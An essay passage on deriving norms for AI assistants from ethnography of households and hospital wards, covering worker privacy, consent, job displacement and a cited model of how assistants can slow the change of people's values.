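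One way to decide whether an AI system should follow a norm is to ask what the norm does among people and whether it would still do that with a machine. Cleaners often overhear family arguments, and the usual norm is not to repeat them. This protects the family enough when the listener is a person who was busy with something else and will forget most of what they heard. A machine could follow the same norm and still keep a searchable record of every argument for ten years, so it also needs a norm about what to keep, which people never needed for cleaners.

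The British workers had already run into this. One found that her employer's speaker still stored a previous worker's name, and wondered, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" An employer would also remember a former nanny, but would not remember everything she had asked a speaker. Several workers wanted employers to delete such records when a job ended.

An assistant also acts in many homes at once. A nanny who misjudges what a family considers private embarrasses one family, but an assistant with the same wrong rule repeats the mistake in every home. A nanny who works for two families knows not to carry gossip between them, whereas an assistant that learned from both homes could reveal one family's information to the other without anyone deciding to share it.

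Some norms of friendship may not apply to AI systems. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), language models predicted that people would often act out of loyalty, but based their own decisions on what they judged to be morally right, which was usually fairness. The paper warns that advice based on such judgments can seem detached from how people behave. But a friend owes you a loyalty that an assistant used by your whole office doesn't, so the models' choice may be right for an assistant even where it would be cold in a friend.

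### Consent and what fieldworkers take

An ethnographer who moves into a household to study its norms faces some of these problems too. The person who invites her in usually has the most authority there. If a live-in nanny keeps working while the ethnographer takes notes, an onlooker could reasonably believe the nanny agrees, which Sarathy and colleagues call apparent consent. They also describe reluctant consent, as when a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a trauma. That silence may count as consent in law, but a considerate driver would notice the passenger's reluctance and offer another route.

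Researchers can reduce the pressure on workers by not recruiting through employers. He et al. found workers through Facebook groups and university mailing lists, and Albayaydh et al. excluded workers whose employers had already taken part. These precautions work for interviews, but an ethnographer observing a household needs the employer's permission to be there. She can speak to the worker alone first and, if the worker prefers, stay away without telling the employer why. Guests and children need a similar way out, which might be as simple as the ethnographer putting her notebook away.

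A signed consent form does little by itself to protect people. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) points out that patients consent to operations they barely understand because they trust the training, licensing and oversight behind the doctor, while websites ask for consent without comparable support. She also describes a "transparency paradox", in which a notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long to read, and a short one leaves out what matters. A company's ethnographer has the same difficulty if she can't say which future models will learn from her notes. Independently enforced limits on who can use the notes would protect people better than a longer form.

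Individual consent also doesn't quite fit norms, because a norm belongs to a group. One villager can agree to talk about her own life, but it is less clear that she can agree for everyone that a company may use the village's mourning customs. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for languages in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*. They warn that collecting data from formerly colonised and Indigenous communities can repeat older forms of extraction, particularly when the companies employ few speakers of the language. They favour partnerships in which communities help direct the work and gain the skills to do it on their own terms. The same approach would be fair for norms, though someone still has to decide who speaks for the community, and it may be the people who already benefit from its norms.

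Workers have a more direct reason to worry. The ethnographer on the ward learned when to pass on a message because nurses and clerks corrected her for two months. If her norm statements make the assistant good enough, the hospital may decide it no longer needs the clerks, who would then have helped train their replacement without extra pay and perhaps without knowing it.

The hospital could fairly reply that it may use the knowledge because nobody owns a norm, staff have always taught newcomers who might take their jobs, and patients benefit if messages arrive at the right time. But that doesn't justify hiding the purpose. Nurse B corrected someone she took to be a colleague learning the job, and she might have said less to a company collecting material for a product. At a minimum, the ethnographer should tell staff what the findings are for before she starts, and the hospital should agree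 with them on what happens to their jobs. If staff are asked properly, some will refuse to take part, and the norm statements will be worse for it.

### When the system changes the norm

Once an assistant is in use, it may affect the norms it was built to follow. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model. Each simulated person has an assistant that builds up a picture of the person's values from their past. Conditions in society gradually change, and the person adapts, but the assistant keeps pulling them back towards its older picture. For a single person in steadily changing conditions, the number of time steps by which their values trail behind works out as

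lag = (1/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

where *w* is how fast the person adapts, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences them, and *λ* is how fast it updates its picture. The paper's default values are 0.05 for *w* and 0.1 for the other two.

| Case | Lag in time steps |
|---|---|
| No influence from the assistant (*α* = 0) | 20 |
| Default settings | 40 |
| Influence five times as strong (*α* = 0.5) | 120 |
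| Influence and updating both five times as strong (*α* = *λ* = 0.5) | 40 |

In simulations of a sudden, extreme change, people with weak assistants recovered quickly, while those with strong assistants stayed out of date. People with strong assistants kept using them because, in the model, people stop only when the assistant disagrees with them, and here the two agreed because both were out of date. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as values change.

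The model contains no data about real people, but the paper cites experiments that support the influence it assumes. Writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views, and short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with effects lasting at least two months. A bigger limitation is that success in the model means keeping up with society. In Jordan, conditions moved towards constant monitoring, and workers would have been better off if employers had lagged behind. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical claims, and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

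Faster updating also creates a risk that the system will learn from behaviour it caused. Suppose the ward's assistant holds back every call during a drug count. After a year its records contain no interruptions, and it might infer that the norm is stronger than ever. But the nurses may have stopped caring about it, or new staff may never have learned it because the assistant always handled the calls. The same could happen in an online community where a model trained on members' replies writes a growing share of them.

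The hospital could keep a few wards without the assistant for comparison, and look separately at interruptions between people, which the assistant doesn't control. The hospital could also check whether the recorded reason for the norm still holds. If the ethnographer comes back, she could ask staff what they would want if the assistant were removed.

None of this would help with a norm like the one in Jordan, where behaviour could stay the same for years because the people it harms can't risk objecting. A schedule for revising norms therefore shouldn't depend only on changes in behaviour. A worker should be able to ask for a review through someone other than her employer, and her complaint should be enough to start one even if every other household seems content.
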